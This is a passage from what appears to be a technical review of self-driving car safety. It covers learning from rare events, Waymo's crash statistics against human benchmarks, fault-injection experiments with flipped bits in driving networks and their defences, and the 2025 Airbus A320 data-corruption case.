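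The theorem assumes that ordinary data average zero, which also limits where developers can use it. A car learns to stay in its lane and stop at red lights from ordinary recordings, so a whole driving system trained without them would drive badly. The theorem is better suited to narrower tasks, such as training simulated traffic to challenge a car in safety tests.

Liu and Feng explain that crashes alone are not enough to train a network to reduce the crash rate. The network has to learn what separates a crash from an escape, so it needs near misses as well as crashes. Many crashes include hard braking, and a network trained only on crashes would have no data showing that braking half a second earlier works. Much of a crash recording is also uninformative, because the minutes before another driver swerves are ordinary driving. Crashes are also scarce, and they become scarcer as the car gets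 safer, which leaves less new data for improving it further.

According to Liu and Feng, standard methods for unbalanced data usually cope with up to about 1,000 common examples for each rare one, while safety-critical perception can involve more than a million. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method intended for more extreme imbalance. It first discards the obviously safe examples, then trains a classifier on the harder ones, and finally fine-tunes the classifier on episodes that end in failure. The method predicted rare failures better than traditional methods at ratios above 10,000 to one, but the tests used a simulated moon lander and a simulated walking robot, which are far simpler than street driving.

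Liu and Feng also claim that rarity alone causes the difficulty, whether or not the distribution of dangerous events has a long tail. This is right about learning a single kind of event but less convincing about the whole task. The simple and varied worlds have the same hazard rate and differ only in the number of kinds of hazard, yet fixing failures works in the simple world and barely works in the varied one.

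### How much one fix can cover

So far, each fix has removed one kind of hazard. If the software learns something more general from an encounter, one fix may remove many related kinds. The table shows the effect in the varied world, with 100,000 kinds of hazard and a million miles of driving.

| Kinds removed by one fix | Separate groups | Miles between encounters with each group | Hazard removed |
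|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1 billion | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 million | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 million | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 | More than 99.99% |

Much of the disagreement about data and models concerns which row of the table describes a real system. Collecting more data adds miles, while a better model might move the system to a lower row.

*Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by researchers mostly at NVIDIA, argues that developers should aim for broad fixes. It models a system with M unhandled scenarios, all equally likely, and assumes that each attempt to fix one succeeds with probability q. Fixing them all then takes an average of (M/q) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M) rounds. With 1,000 scenarios and a 50 per cent success rate, that is about 15,000 rounds. The last 100 scenarios take more than two thirds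 of them, because the system meets an unhandled scenario less often as fewer remain.

If the 1,000 scenarios fall into 100 groups of 10, and a developer tries to fix a whole group in each round, the same formula applies with 100 in place of 1,000. Even if only 25 per cent of these attempts succeed, the work takes about 2,100 rounds. The advantage disappears if scenarios have little in common or if broad fixes are much harder. The proof also assumes that no fix breaks anything else. This is optimistic, as the software release that made Waymo's cars pass school buses shows.

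Chang and colleagues' main example is a pair of crashes involving the same automated system, a fatal one with a parked fire truck in 2023 and another with a parked school bus in 2025. They infer that the developer had fixed the fire truck case too narrowly. The evidence is thin, since they rely on the absence of later reports of fire truck crashes and not on any record of what the developer changed. The example also shows why it is hard to group similar situations. A driver can often pass a parked fire truck slowly and carefully but must stay stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, so a fix that taught a car to treat them alike could make it handle one of them worse.

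End-to-end learning and vision-language models, which learn from huge collections of images and text, may both allow driving systems to learn more general lessons. Liu and Feng note that people learn to drive in less than 100 hours and suggest that a model with general knowledge might also need few driving examples. The 100 hours exclude the learner's many years of experience with people, weather and moving objects, but general training is meant to supply something similar. Liu and Feng present this as a hope, without evidence from a driving test, and warn that such models still hallucinate, meaning they produce confident but false output.

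To test convincingly whether the extra data or the new model helps, researchers would train the same system with and without it, then compare the two versions on rare situations kept out of the training set. Waymo's own conclusion against pure end-to-end systems is weaker evidence than an independent comparison of this kind would be.

Koopman warns that training on a known edge case may not fix it. He cites a March 2026 *Wired* article about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that end-to-end learning is the cause, because engineers may struggle to identify which training data will correct an unwanted behavior, but he says the question is still open. One failed attempt cannot settle it, particularly since mistakes by remote assistants may explain some of the violations. Still, school buses are common, brightly marked and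 easy to stage on a closed road, so if more examples were enough, this should have been one of the easier cases to fix.

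## What crash statistics from driverless fleets show

Calculating a crash rate requires mileage as well as crash counts, and Waymo is the only American operator that publishes enough mileage data for a detailed comparison with human drivers. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, about a third of them in Phoenix and most of the rest in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles.

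Waymo's researchers have published their method in peer-reviewed journals. Kusano and colleagues found that the company's driverless cars had 80 per cent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles than human drivers would have had. Their *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. Waymo now applies the same method to its whole record.

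| Outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79 to 85) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77 to 85) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85 to 99) |

The counts are calculated from the reductions that Waymo publishes. Waymo shows its confidence intervals as error bars on charts. The intervals here are calculated from the counts with the same Poisson method, and they account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the human benchmark.

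The reduction in injury crashes varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with about 93. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### How researchers build a human benchmark

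Waymo's crash counts come from reports to NHTSA, whose Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. Until June 2025, they had to report even trivial contact. In 41 per cent of the collisions Waymo has reported, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. NHTSA raised the threshold for property damage in June 2025, so a drop in reports after that date does not by itself mean safer driving.

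The human figures come from police crash records and state mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and counts the vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, so comparing Waymo's rate with human crashes per mile would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

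NHTSA estimates that human drivers do not report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo does not correct the other two outcomes in the table, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are on those outcomes.

Adjusting for where the cars drive matters more. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70 per cent of its driving downtown should be compared with a rate of 4.8, which is what human drivers would average with that mix of driving. Waymo divides each city into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by its own mileage there.

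In San Francisco, this weighting produces a rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers. *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and found a rate of 1.27. Correcting for under-reporting raises that to about 1.87, which would shrink Waymo's reduction in San Francisco from 90 per cent to 64. The regional figure is probably too low, because it includes much quieter streets than those where Waymo's cars do most of their driving. But the gap shows how much of the San Francisco result depends on the weighting. Waymo publishes the data for each cell, so other researchers can check it.

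The human rate also changes between releases. In Waymo's figures up to March 2026 it was 3.91 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 three months later. Expansion into quieter districts could explain some of this drop, but Waymo also seems to have recalculated part of the benchmark. In Phoenix, the expected number of serious crashes was about 9.5 in both releases, even though the cars had driven another 11.6 million miles there.

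### Can outsiders trust the company's data?

Waymo writes its own crash reports and measures its own miles, so critics have called for more independent evaluations, according to Quartz (2026). NHTSA can take action against a company that reports incorrectly, as it did after Cruise failed to fully report the San Francisco crash. If Waymo's true injury rate were equal to the human one, the company would need to have overstated its miles by a factor of 5.6 to produce these results.

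The IIHS study is the best check so far on Waymo's own results. Three researchers read the crash narratives and kept only the crashes in which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. This removes minor crashes from Waymo's total, whereas Waymo's method adds estimated unreported crashes to the human total. The 64 remaining crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles, give a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95 per cent interval 0.25 to 0.40). The injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower than that of human drivers (ratio 0.19, interval 0.11 to 0.32), very close to Waymo's own result.

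Since two different methods agree, a large error in the handling of unreported crashes is unlikely. But the studies are not fully independent, because both use Waymo's mileage and two of the IIHS authors had worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies.

The IIHS researchers may also have excluded too many crashes. Police had some involvement in 16 per cent of the crashes they judged too minor to report, across all companies. If that share applies to the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they excluded, about 49 more should count. Waymo's rate would then be about 2.3 per million miles, still 44 per cent below the human rate. Teoh and colleagues interpret the 16 per cent as a sign of consistent coding, and point out that they counted every doubtful case against the automated vehicles.

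Results for single cities or crash types are much less certain. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 per cent higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on only two crashes. Across all four cities, its cars had three reportable crashes with cyclists. The ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate for these crashes was 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, which is consistent with anything from a large improvement to a serious problem.

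### Which human drivers, and whose mistakes?

The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo defends this choice by saying it wants to know how its service changes the number of crashes on today's roads. That is a reasonable question, but beating the average does not show that the cars drive as well as a sober, attentive person. A careful driver would need an injury-crash rate less than a fifth of the average to match Waymo's. Some people may achieve this, but nobody has good figures for the miles that sober, attentive people drive.

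Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25 million miles of Waymo's driving. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of cars in the benchmark explains little of the difference.

The ADS crash rate includes many crashes that the ADS did not cause, but the human rate also includes drivers whom somebody else hit. IIHS researchers thought that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. Among the two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's car rear-ended another vehicle in 2 and was rear-ended in 13.

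An automated car could still provoke rear-end crashes by braking unexpectedly. If Waymo's cars did this often, other vehicles should hit them from behind more often than they hit human drivers. The IIHS estimates that this happens 40 per cent less often, though the interval just includes no difference (0.35 to 1.03). Unexpected braking may therefore cause some crashes, but not enough to cancel the benefit of the cars' other behaviour. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes between other vehicles that its car contributed to without touching either one. Police records also omit vehicles that contribute without contact, so the two counts are comparable, but neither includes this kind of harm.

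Empty cars bias the injury figures in Waymo's favour. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 cars in the IIHS sample, and 81 per cent of the crashes involving these empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent when the car was occupied. Waymo replies that airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82 per cent. This shows that the cars have fewer hard impacts, not just fewer people to injure.

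Waymo also pools data from all its software versions. Between its two 2026 data releases, the fleet drove another 50.7 million miles and the injury total rose by about 27, compared with the 36 expected at the earlier rate. That difference could be due to chance, so it does not show that the newest software is safer. It is still reassuring, because a large deterioration would probably have been visible. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found a falling crash rate per mile in federal data, although the number of accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

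### What the record says about deaths

Waymo does not publish fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. Waymo includes them in the serious-injury category, which contains only three crashes, so at most three were fatal, unless police reports that Waymo has not yet obtained add to the total. The table shows the bound from the RAND calculation for each possible number of fatal crashes.

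| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper limit on the rate per 100 million miles (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

The IIHS data offer a better comparison for Waymo than the national figure of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. The national figure counts each death once, while Waymo counts every fatal crash that involves one of its cars, even if another driver caused it. The IIHS data count human drivers the same way Waymo counts its cars. Excluding freeways, 4,895 drivers in the four urban areas were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles.

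With zero or one fatal crash, Waymo could claim with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below this benchmark, but with two or three it could not. The low number of serious injuries makes a high death rate less likely but does not rule it out.

### Dangerous driving that causes no crash

Hawkins (2026) reported that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Crash statistics omit serious harm that a robotaxi can cause without a collision, such as by delaying an ambulance. They also omit dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused a crash.

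The software release that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses was in use for about 18 million miles. At Waymo's average rate, the cars would have had about 12 injury crashes in that distance, compared with 68 for human drivers. Suppose the cars passed 100 school buses illegally and hit a child in one of those cases. That would make 13 injury crashes instead of 12, which is still 81 per cent below the human rate. Software can therefore have a very good average and still have a fault that parents and regulators would not accept. The average also does not show who bears the risk, because the people the software protects at intersections are mostly not the children getting off the bus.

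Waymo's figures contain even less information about the construction zones. The company's comparison covers only surface streets, and the cars that drove into closed freeway lanes didn't hit anyone, so either fact alone would exclude these events. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, quotes the company's description of them as "largely isolated incidents" and notes that it has relied on its crash record in earlier disputes. But a low injury rate on city streets is poor evidence that the cars are safe around closed freeway lanes, and California's DMV had good reason to act on the repeated behaviour without waiting for a car to hit a road worker.

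### Companies that publish less

IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other companies because they do not publish the mileage needed. It judged 10 of Zoox's crashes from 2021 to 2024 serious enough to report to the police, including crashes with a safety driver on board. Ten such crashes would equal the human rate if Zoox's cars had driven 2.5 million miles, but would be 75 per cent below it if they had driven 10 million.

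The same problem applies to Tesla's robotaxis. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times, but an investigation does not supply a crash rate. Mileage from Tesla's supervised cars would not be a substitute, because human drivers prevent some crashes that the software would otherwise cause. NHTSA's order does not cover Chinese cities. To judge the fleets there, researchers would need a complete list of crashes, the driverless mileage and a benchmark for local drivers, not just a company's total of trips or kilometres.

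Waymo's record cannot substitute for this missing evidence, because two driverless fleets in the same city can perform very differently. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless cars in San Francisco with human Uber drivers, using mileage that companies had reported to California regulators. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human drivers', but Cruise's was much higher. The sample was small, about a million miles for Waymo and three quarters of a million for Cruise, and it included minor crashes.

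*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage data. The share of crashes that involve only one vehicle is between a fifth and just over half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. The method works for every company that files reports, but it does not measure how often a fleet crashes, so a fleet that crashed ten times as often could have the same favourable mix. Waymo accounts for 79 per cent of the driverless crashes in the comparison, so the result is weak evidence about other companies.

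Disengagement counts, which California has collected for years from companies that test with safety drivers, cannot replace the missing crash rates, because they depend on how readily the drivers take over. Suppose company A's drivers take over every 1,000 miles, and 1 in 1,000 of those takeovers prevents a crash. Company B tells its drivers to wait longer, so they take over every 10,000 miles, but 1 in 20 of those takeovers prevents a crash. B has a tenth as many disengagements per mile, but without a driver its cars would crash every 200,000 miles, compared with every million for A. The counts also depend on whether a company tests on empty suburban roads or downtown, and they stop when the company removes its safety drivers.

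### Searching crash reports for edge cases

NHTSA's reports include a written account of each crash, which may reveal more about rare situations than the totals do. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Performance in Mixed Traffic*, published through the University of California, used large language models to search these accounts in two ways. In one, the model looked for phrases that suggest high risk and for accounts that differ from the rest. In the other, it turned each account into a set of variables, and a clustering program grouped similar crashes so that small, unusual groups stood out.

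The edge cases more often involved odd behaviour by the other road user, people outside motor vehicles, unusual road features and disengagement of the ADS. These are plausible places to look for weaknesses, and the method can sort thousands of reports faster than human readers. But the method may have produced part of this result. If its list of high-risk phrases includes words for pedestrians or takeovers, it will select more crashes that involve them.

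Language models also make mistakes with these reports. In Jang's similar project, the model's crash type agreed with the form's structured fields 74 per cent of the time. The contact points on the vehicles showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model recognised only 7 of them. Jang attributes this to the companies' wording, which the model tended to follow even when told to consider only the points of contact. Narratives also omit facts, which no model can then recover from the text. Nearly half of the reports that named a police agency in a separate field did not mention the police in the narrative.

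A situation that is unusual among crashes may be common on the road. If cars meet cyclists every day and almost never hit them, a cyclist crash will look like an anomaly in the crash data even though the software handles cyclists well. To distinguish such a case from a real weakness, researchers would need to know how often the cars met cyclists without crashing.

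## Experiments that inject hardware and software faults

In fault injection, researchers cause a fault on purpose in a laboratory and record what the vehicle does. This lets them also study faults that don't end in a crash, which crash reports leave out.

Researchers usually start with a normal run in a simulator, then repeat it with one fault and compare the two runs. They may freeze a camera image, add noise to a lidar reading, delay a message between two programs, or change a single bit in a processor or in the stored weights of a neural network. The survey *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) also describes a cruder method, running the hardware at unusual temperatures or voltages.

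Bits also flip in ordinary use, for example when a high-energy particle from cosmic radiation strikes a chip. Such a fault is transient, because the circuit works normally afterwards. A worn or badly made circuit can produce wrong values as long as it stays in use.

### What one flipped bit does

Computers often store a number in 32 bits: 1 for the sign, 8 for an exponent and 23 for a fraction. For most numbers, the value is:

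±(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

For 0.5, the exponent bits are 01111110, or 126, and the fraction is zero, which gives 1 × 2⁻¹. The effect of a fault depends on which bit flips.

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit (0 to 1) | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second-highest exponent bit (1 to 0) | About 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit (0 to 1) | 1.0 |
| Highest fraction bit (0 to 1) | 0.75 |
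| Lowest fraction bit (0 to 1) | About 0.50000006 |

The 32-bit floating-point format stores 0.5 with an exponent field of 126. Flipping the field's highest bit, which is worth 128, raises the field to 254 and the value to 2¹²⁷. Flipping the lowest fraction bit adds only 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, to the value of 0.5.

Neural networks calculate mostly with numbers near zero, and every number between −2 and 2 has a 0 in its highest exponent bit. Flipping that bit always increases the number's magnitude, often enormously. Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 moves the number towards zero, where most of the correct values are. In a 16-bit format with a smaller exponent, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768, which is badly wrong but much less extreme than the result in a format with a larger exponent.

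### Why most faults disappear

Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) made the first detailed measurements of these effects in neural-network chips, in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*. They simulated a chip running four image-recognition networks, flipped one random bit per run, and checked whether the network's top answer changed. In one run, it changed from a truck to a bird. For AlexNet, one of the four networks, the top answer changed in 0.38 per cent of runs when the chip used 32-bit numbers of the kind shown above, and in 7.19 per cent when it used another 32-bit format with 21 bits for the whole-number part.

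Two routine operations remove many errors inside a network. The first replaces every negative value with zero, so if a fault changes −3 to −6, the result is still zero. The second, called max pooling, keeps only the largest value in a small group. If a group contains 0.5, 2.1, 0.9 and 1.4, and a fault changes 0.5 to 1.0, the network still passes on 2.1. But if the fault changes 0.5 to 1.7 × 10³⁸, the network passes on that number, and the next layer spreads the error further. In AlexNet with 16-bit numbers, these operations masked about 84 per cent of faults before the last layer.

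The 2025 retrospective *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, by Li and colleagues, collects results from later studies. In two driving networks, about 1 in 1,000 injected errors changed the output.

The rest of the driving software masks more errors. Suppose a fault makes a pedestrian disappear from one camera frame. The lidar may still detect the pedestrian, and the tracking software keeps a record of an object for a while after the sensors stop detecting it. At 7.5 frames a second, a car doing 30 mph travels only 1.8 metres before the next frame arrives. The Uber car in Tempe had less of this protection, because its software kept discarding the woman's earlier positions.

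Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested two complete driving systems in simulation, one from NVIDIA and one from Baidu. They made 2,400 random bit flips in the graphics processor (GPU) that ran NVIDIA's system. Only 1.9 per cent changed a steering, throttle or brake command, and none put the car in danger. Another 7.35 per cent crashed or froze the software, which is easier to handle than a changed command because a monitor can detect a frozen program and switch to a backup.

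### Searching for the dangerous few

Random injection finds dangerous faults slowly, so Jha and colleagues developed a method to predict them. They define a car's safety margin as the distance it can travel without hitting anything, minus the distance it needs to stop. A fault is dangerous if it reduces a positive margin to zero or below.

To find such faults, the researchers built a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how each quantity in the driving system depends on the others. They trained it on simulated drives with and without faults. For each frame of a new drive, the model estimated how each possible fault would change the car's speed and direction one step later, and the program recalculated the margin. The researchers then simulated only the faults that the model predicted would be dangerous.

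In one example, another car cuts in front of the self-driving car on a motorway and reduces its margin from 20 metres to 2. A fault then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the self-driving car can no longer stop in time. With a 20-metre margin, the same fault would probably have done no harm.

Testing Baidu's system with 41 types of fault in each of 2,400 frames of a drive would have required 98,400 simulations and taken 615 days. The Bayesian method selected 561 faults from three drives in under 4 hours, and simulation confirmed 460 of them as hazards, meaning that the car came within a metre of an obstacle or left its lane. About 5,000 random injections over several weeks produced no hazards.

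The contrast between 460 and zero overstates the Bayesian search's advantage, because the two searches did not use the same faults. Many of the random injections were bit flips in NVIDIA's system, whereas the Bayesian search replaced whole outputs of Baidu's software with wrong values, such as full throttle. The three drives had 295,200 possible faults of this kind. If 460 of them are hazardous, 5,000 random picks should include about 8, so random search would probably find some hazardous faults, though far more slowly.

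The 460 hazards occurred in only 68 of 7,200 frames. Many of these frames were moments when the software first detected a pedestrian or when the car had just begun to brake, so engineers could concentrate further tests on such moments.

### Corrupted weights and lost frames

A wrong value in a single calculation usually disappears with the next frame, but a flipped bit in a stored weight affects every frame until the computer reloads the network. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies flipped weight bits in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Its network has more than 53 billion possible pairs of bits to flip.

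The researchers first ranked the weights by their influence on the predicted path. Among the top 100, they looked for the bits that changed the path most in a chosen direction, such as left. They then corrupted the network during simulated drives, when the car was close to another vehicle or the edge of its lane.

| How the researchers chose the two bits | When they flipped them | Forward collisions | Side collisions |
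|---|---|---|---|
| At random | At random | 0% | 0% |
| By search | At random | 21.5% | 59% |
| By search | At a risky moment | 24.5% | 61% |

The choice of bits mattered far more than the timing. A newer version of OpenPilot was also vulnerable, with forward collisions in 27.5 per cent of a smaller set of runs. These results show that some pairs of bits are very dangerous, but not that radiation is likely to flip such a pair. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that hundreds of random flips were harmless in networks that control robots, but a few chosen ones could reduce the success rate to zero. An attacker who can choose the bits is therefore a much greater threat than random faults.

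Simulated computers also leave out some of the timing problems of real ones. Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, avoid this by running the driving software on the kind of small computer a vehicle might carry, while a simulator supplies the camera images and receives the steering commands. Their main contribution is a language model that writes fault tests, which they estimate cuts the preparation time for each type of fault from 12 hours to 10 minutes. The table shows how a modular research system performed in the hand-written tests they used as a reference.

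| Camera frames lost | Successful overtaking | Successful car-following | Successful sharp turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.1% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 2% | 87.5% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 5% | 73.8% | 97.9% | 96.3% |
| 10% | 54.6% | 94.2% | 88.8% |

The cameras ran at 10 frames a second, so a 10 per cent loss meant losing about one frame a second from each camera. This loss hardly affected car-following but ruined nearly half the overtaking attempts, so a test of car-following alone would have made the system look robust.

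Yuan and Kurdahi also flipped bits at different stages of the system. Faults did the least harm in perception and the most in control, because later stages can still correct a perception error, while a wrong control command goes straight to the steering or brakes. This explanation should hold for any modular design, but the success rates do not apply to commercial vehicles because the test system was a small research program.

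### When the hardware gives no warning

Silent data corruption occurs when a processor produces a wrong result without any error signal. Most injection experiments imitate it by flipping one or two bits, but Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* that real corruption can look quite different. They simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates, fixed one signal permanently at 0 or 1, and ran 63 small programs on it. The simulations took more than three million hours of simulator time and produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption.

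About 51 per cent of the corrupted values were zero, and another 48 per cent were wrong but looked like ordinary numbers. Only 1 per cent were infinities or the special code for "not a number", which software can easily detect. Fewer than 40 per cent of the bit-flip errors involved a single bit. Faults in the GPU's control circuits often corrupted between 20 and 75 per cent of the output from the affected part of the chip.

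These results cover permanent defects in one data-centre design, not radiation strikes on a car's computer, but they suggest that experiments with single bit flips may miss an important kind of failure. One neuron that wrongly outputs zero may not matter, but if a large block of an image-processing layer becomes zero, the system could fail to detect a pedestrian.

### Defences and what they cost

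Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that the hardware uses to check each word of data. For a 64-bit word, 7 check bits are enough to locate any single flipped bit, and an eighth distinguishes one flip from two. The memory can therefore correct single flips and detect double ones, but it needs an eighth more storage. It would correct the pairs of flips in the OpenPilot experiment unless both were in the same word. It would still detect those, so the car could reload the network or stop. But it cannot detect that a processor calculated a wrong number before storing it. The silent corruption in Tung and colleagues' simulated GPU occurred even though the GPU had error-correcting memory.

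Range checks can catch some of these wrong results. Engineers record the normal range of values in each layer of a network, add a margin, and treat anything outside as an error. In AlexNet's last layer, values normally run from about −5.5 to 15.8. With a 10 per cent margin, the check would reject anything below −6.1 or above 17.4, so it would catch 1.7 × 10³⁸ but not a change from 0.5 to 1.0. In Li and colleagues' tests, which used single bit flips, range checks caught 92.5 per cent of the faults that would have changed a network's answer. However, about half of the corrupted values that Tung and colleagues found were zero, and the check would miss these because zero lies within the normal range of most layers.

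The table compares the main defences. The figures for range limits and latches come from Li and colleagues' retrospective, and those for duplicated and triplicated computation come from Tung and colleagues.

| Defence | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two | One eighth more memory |
| Limits that pull extreme values back into range | Makes networks 3 to 50 times more resilient | Negligible extra computation |
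| Stronger latches (circuits that hold single bits) for the most sensitive bits | 100 times fewer latch failures | About 20% more latch area |
| Two copies of a computation | Detects a difference between them | Twice the computation |
| Three copies with a majority vote | Corrects an error in one copy | Three times the computation |

Duplication detects any difference between the copies, including the zeros that range checks miss. But comparing every intermediate value also triggers alarms about the many faults that the network would have masked. Comparing only the final commands avoids most of these alarms. According to *Argus* (2025), Waymo fits redundant hardware that can take over immediately when a fault occurs.

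### Why identical copies can fail together

Redundant computers protect against faults that hit one computer at a time. Suppose each of two computers has a random hardware fault once every million hours on average, and each fault disables it for an hour. If these faults are independent, both computers are down in the same hour only about once in a trillion hours. Now suppose both computers run the same software, which has a design fault that a certain situation triggers once every 100,000 hours. Both computers then make the same mistake at the same moment, so the pair still fails once every 100,000 hours.

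Engineers call this a common-cause fault. In the left-turn example, two identical computers with the same wrong constant would both record the oncoming car at 20 mph instead of 30, so comparing their outputs would not reveal the error. A shared power supply can defeat redundancy in a similar way.

A diverse backup does the same job by a different method. NVIDIA's system had a separate network that looked for empty road instead of recognising objects. When Jha and colleagues deleted an obstacle from the main object list, this network could still show that the space was occupied. Baidu's system had no such network and was more vulnerable to missing obstacles and wrong lane types. The researchers attribute part of the difference to the backup, but the two systems also drove in different simulated scenes. They did not measure the resources the backup used, though one extra network should need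 fewer than a second copy of all the perception software.

Diversity between channels only protects against causes of failure that they do not share. Two different networks that use the same camera will both miss a pedestrian hidden by glare. The experiment with 27 versions of one program showed that even separately written versions can fail on the same inputs.

### The Airbus A320 in October 2025

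A recent case of suspected data corruption in service involved conventional flight software, with no AI. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark briefly descended without a command. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* reports that the autopilot corrected the deviation after several seconds. The crew diverted to Tampa, and 15 injuries were reported, according to Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025).

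On 28 November, Airbus (2025) said its analysis had shown that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls. According to a working paper for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, the weakness comes from the combination of hardware and software in the elevator aileron computer, which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. In a preliminary assessment, Airbus called the computer's malfunction a contributing factor. In the worst case, the elevators could have moved hard enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

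About 6,000 aircraft needed the fix. ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025) reports that the European regulator ordered airlines to complete it before each aircraft's first flight on 30 November, two days after Airbus's announcement. The Nation's *Airbus Confirms A320 Fleet Fix Near Completion After Global Safety Scare* describes the fix as modifying or replacing computers that ran one vulnerable software version.

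The case combines a random fault, a particle striking one computer on one aircraft, with a common-cause fault, a weakness shared by every aircraft with that version. Fixing only the aircraft that descended would have left thousands of others exposed.

### How often such faults occur in service

Injection measures what happens after a fault occurs. To estimate risk, engineers also need to know how often faults occur:

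dangerous failures per hour = faults per hour × share of faults that are dangerous

Jha and colleagues injected 5,000 random faults without causing a hazard, which helps to estimate the share of faults that are dangerous. If the injections are treated as one sample, the zero-failure bound of 3.0/n puts that share below 0.06 per cent, or 1 in 1,667, for the simulated drives. If a car's computer has a fault every 1,000 hours, there could still be a dangerous failure every 1.7 million hours, which is more often than human drivers at 30 mph cause a death. If it has a fault every million hours, the limit is one dangerous failure every 1.7 billion hours. The experiment does not show which of these fault rates is more realistic.

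Researchers who calculate a failure rate therefore have to take the fault rate from another source. In 2017, Li and colleagues extrapolated one from measurements of an older chip technology, after correcting a mistake they had found in the published figures. They used it to compare their chip with the limit in the car industry's hardware standard. The rate at which an experiment injects faults does not show how often faults occur in practice. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), a study of language models, describes its experiments as stress tests because it injected faults more often than they are reported in large computer systems.

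Tung and colleagues cite data-centre evidence from the training of Meta's Llama 3 language model on up to 16,000 GPUs, where silent data corruption caused 1.4 per cent of the unexpected GPU interruptions. A car's computer has a different design and must cope with heat, cold and vibration, so this figure may not hold for vehicles. Fleet operators could measure their own fault rate by logging memory corrections, computer restarts and disagreements between duplicate computers, along with each computer's running hours.

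## Finding rare failures in simulation and on test tracks

In a simulator, engineers can repeat a dangerous moment as often as they like without hurting anyone. But if they draw the simulated traffic at random from normal driving, a rare failure takes an enormous number of runs to measure. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the approximate number of runs, N, for a failure with probability p and a relative standard error of ε:

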